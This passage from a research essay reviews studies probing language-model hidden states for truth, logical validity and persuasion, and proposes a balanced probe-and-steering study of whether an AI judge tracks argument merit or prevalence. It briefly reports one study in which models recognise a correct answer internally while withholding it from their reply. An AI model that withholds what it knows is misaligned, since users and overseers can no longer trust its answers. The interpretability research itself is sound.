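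Unfamiliar phrasing is also a problem. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that, across several model families, datasets and probing methods, true and false statements became harder to tell apart inside models after superficial changes in presentation. The paper concludes that models rely on a statement's resemblance to their training data to judge whether it is true. A merit probe might likewise work on the innocence argument in its usual wording but fail when the argument is phrased as "the noose comes without an eraser". Its errors would then fall mostly on unusually worded arguments, so the probe would appear to favour familiar text even if the judge's ratings did not.

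### Whether hidden states contain more than the answers

Evidence is mixed on whether a model's hidden states contain more information about correctness than its answers do. If they don't, there is little reason to look for unreported judgments of merit.

In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) computed the average difference between activations for correct and incorrect answers to 50 questions, then used this direction to choose answers to new questions. Across five small models, this method beat choosing the most probable answer by up to 32 percentage points on science and general knowledge, and by 38 to 52 points on TruthfulQA. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the models contain more information about correctness than their answers use. But the grammar test with the instruction-tuned Gemma model showed that the probability of an answer's wording is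 a poor measure of what a model would say if asked.

The gains on TruthfulQA matter most here, because popular answers to its questions are often wrong. The hidden states might encode that an answer is wrong even when the model gives it because it is popular. Alternatively, the probe might have learned the typical style of that dataset's correct answers, which would fit the failure of Liu and colleagues' TruthfulQA probes on other data.

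Other comparisons in 2026 found small gains or none:

- *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added hidden states to information available from a model's output. It measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random error above a random correct answer. The gains were 0.029 and 0.060 on multiple-choice questions for two models. On a task about whether identifiers exist, where the output already allowed near-perfect detection, they were 0.002 and 0.004.
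- In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states predicted correctness at most about three percentage points better than features of the prompt, which was within the noise. The paper points out that correctness depends on the world, so a model needn't represent it at all.
- *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that ten simple features of the visible answer did as well as hidden-state probes, or better, when models wrote answers in the ordinary way.
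- Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, in *Masked by Consensus*, predicted whether a model would answer correctly from its hidden states as it read the question. On standard tests, hidden states from a different model worked about equally well, so the probes may have been measuring how hard the question was.

Some falsehoods may also be hard to detect from internal states. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?*, argue that these states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge. One kind of false output produced internal states much like those of factual output, and standard detection methods failed on it. The premise that executions save money could be an example, because a model may recall it as readily as a fact.

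Two other studies did find more in the hidden states than in the answers. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) estimated economic statistics from hidden states using a few dozen labelled examples. These estimates were often more accurate than the numbers the models wrote, especially for less common statistics. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) gave eight models questions with several candidate answers and used their hidden states to identify the answer each model recognised as correct. It succeeded 70% to 87% of the time, against 25% by chance, and recognition stayed high when a model withheld the answer. Hidden states can therefore contain information that is missing from a model's answers, at least when the model withholds it or has trouble expressing it as a number. It is still unknown whether an argument's popularity can suppress a model's judgment of its merit in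 the same way.

### Validity and believable conclusions

The closest existing study to a probe of merit is *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025), which used *syllogisms*, short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. A syllogism is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. Validity is only one part of merit, but it has an exact definition. The study included both valid and invalid syllogisms, each with both true and false real-world conclusions. For example, "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; therefore some dogs are cats" is valid, but its conclusion is false.

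The table shows how often Qwen2.5-32B correctly judged validity.

| Syllogism | Immediate answer | After written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, true conclusion | 100% | 98.7% |
| Valid, false conclusion | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Invalid, true conclusion | 67.5% | 86.6% |
| Invalid, false conclusion | 98.0% | 100% |

When the model answered immediately, its accuracy was about 35 points lower if a valid argument had a false conclusion or an invalid one had a true conclusion. When it wrote out its reasoning first, the gap was about 10 points. The model was treating believable conclusions as a sign of good logic, much as people do. Nearly everyone accepts that some dogs are canines, so this looks more like a bias towards consensus than towards prevalence.

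Bertolazzi and colleagues then compared the direction that separates "valid" from "invalid" verdicts with the one that separates "true" from "false" verdicts on single statements. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity was 0.48 to 0.64 in the two main models, while the validity direction's similarity to the directions for two unrelated properties was between −0.17 and 0.13. Steering with the truth direction changed verdicts about validity, and vice versa.

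The researchers calculated these directions from the models' own verdicts rather than the correct labels. When Qwen2.5 answered immediately, about two thirds of the syllogisms it called valid had true conclusions, compared with under two fifths of those it called invalid. A direction calculated from such groups will partly measure whether the conclusion is true, even if the model also represents validity separately. This imbalance can't fully explain the similarity between the directions, because written reasoning nearly removed the imbalance without making the directions significantly less similar. Both directions may also include a general tendency to approve, since the researchers measured them just before the model answered "valid" or "true".

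The similarity also doesn't determine how biased a judge will be. Across models and prompts, the bias tended to be larger when the directions were more similar, but written reasoning greatly reduced the bias while the similarity stayed about the same. Bertolazzi and colleagues also reduced the bias by adding a vector that represented the difference between the two tasks. In Qwen2.5, the 35-point effect fell to 7 points and accuracy rose from 81.6% to 82.2%. For Qwen3-14B, they report that accuracy rose from 86.5% to 96.7%, but the second figure may be a copying error, because it is identical to the accuracy they give for the same model with written reasoning.

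### Probes for persuasion

Researchers have come closest to probing arguments in ordinary prose by studying persuasion. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) trained linear probes to detect whether the listener in a conversation was persuaded, which strategy the persuader used, and what personality the listener had. Signs of successful persuasion peaked around the midpoint of conversations between people, but appeared only in the last one or two turns of synthetic conversations.

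None of these labels indicates whether the persuader's reasons supported the conclusion. A probe for successful persuasion could respond to the listener saying "you've convinced me", or to a weak argument that happened to work. Such a probe shows that a model's activations contain information about how a conversation is going, which is useful for studying manipulation, but it can't measure an argument's merit.

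### A probe study of merit and prevalence

A study of arguments would start with equal numbers of good common, good rare, bad common and bad rare arguments, with experts rating how good each one is. Researchers would count how often each argument occurs in the training text of the model judging them, so they would need an open model whose training text is public.

Balance is essential because a difference between averages picks up everything that differs between the groups. Suppose that merit shifts the activations by $m$ and being common shifts them by $c$. If 80% of the good arguments are common but only 20% of the weak ones, then

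$$\mu_{\text{good}}-\mu_{\text{weak}}=m+(0.8-0.2)\,c=m+0.6\,c.$$

The supposed merit direction would have a large prevalence component. With equal cells, the last term disappears. In the extreme case, where every good argument is common and every weak one is rare, no one could tell from the data which property the probe had learned. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) demonstrates the same problem in truth probes whose training labels coincide with another property.

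The model would next read each argument, and the researchers would record its activations at the final token. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) subtracted the average activation, trained probes on 70% of each dataset and tested them on the rest. For arguments, it would be better to reserve whole topics for testing. Otherwise a probe could succeed by learning what the experts thought of particular points about the death penalty. The researchers should record activations before and after asking for a rating, because those recorded just before the answer may mostly reflect the number the model is about to give.

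Researchers would train one probe for merit and another for prevalence, then test each on the other's labels. If common and rare arguments in the test set are equally likely to be good, a probe that detects only merit should do no better than chance at telling common arguments from rare ones. It should also be about as accurate at judging merit on rare arguments as on common ones. If it were 80% accurate on common arguments and 55% on rare ones, the model might have learned other people's verdicts on familiar arguments without being able to assess a new one.

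Each probe also has to outperform simpler predictors. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), a probe on Llama 3.1 8B identified the kind of capability a user's request requires with 94% accuracy, but a classifier using only word counts reached 83%. On requests with misleading wording, accuracy fell to 60% for the probe and 39% for the word-count classifier. A study of merit should compare its probe with word counts, length, perplexity and the judge's own rating. If the probe predicts expert ratings no better than the judge's rating does, it gives no evidence that the judge has information about merit that is missing from its rating.

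The last step is to shift the judge's internal state along each direction while it reads an argument and see how its rating changes. The direction that best detects a property may not be the best for steering. In one comparison in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), a direction adjusted for other variation in the texts steered sentiment only 22% to 54% as strongly as the plain difference between averages. Researchers should try both. They should also add random directions of the same size, to check whether any disturbance would have the same effect, and reverse the scale in some trials so that a high number means a weak argument. A direction that merely makes the judge choose high numbers would raise ratings on both scales.

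| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The merit probe works on rare arguments and new topics, and only the merit direction changes ratings | The judge follows merit, as far as the experts' ratings capture it |
| The merit probe works, but the prevalence direction also changes ratings | The judge has information about merit but favours or penalises common points anyway, and removing that direction might help |
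| The merit probe works only on common arguments | The model may have learned verdicts on familiar arguments |
| The merit probe also sorts common from rare arguments | The model mixes the two properties, or the researchers failed to match the cells |
| Both probes work, but neither direction changes ratings | The judge doesn't use the information at that layer, or these directions are poor for steering |
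| The merit probe does no better than word counts | There is no evidence that the model represents merit, though a larger sample or a non-linear probe might find some |

The second result would be the most useful, because developers could then improve the judge without teaching it anything new about arguments. It would also be easy to get by mistake if the common and rare arguments weren't equally good, so new raters should check that they are before anyone tries to remove the direction.

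With 200 test arguments, a probe at chance has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so a small leak of prevalence into the merit probe would go unnoticed. Outsiders also can't run the study on the leading commercial judges, because it requires access to their activations.
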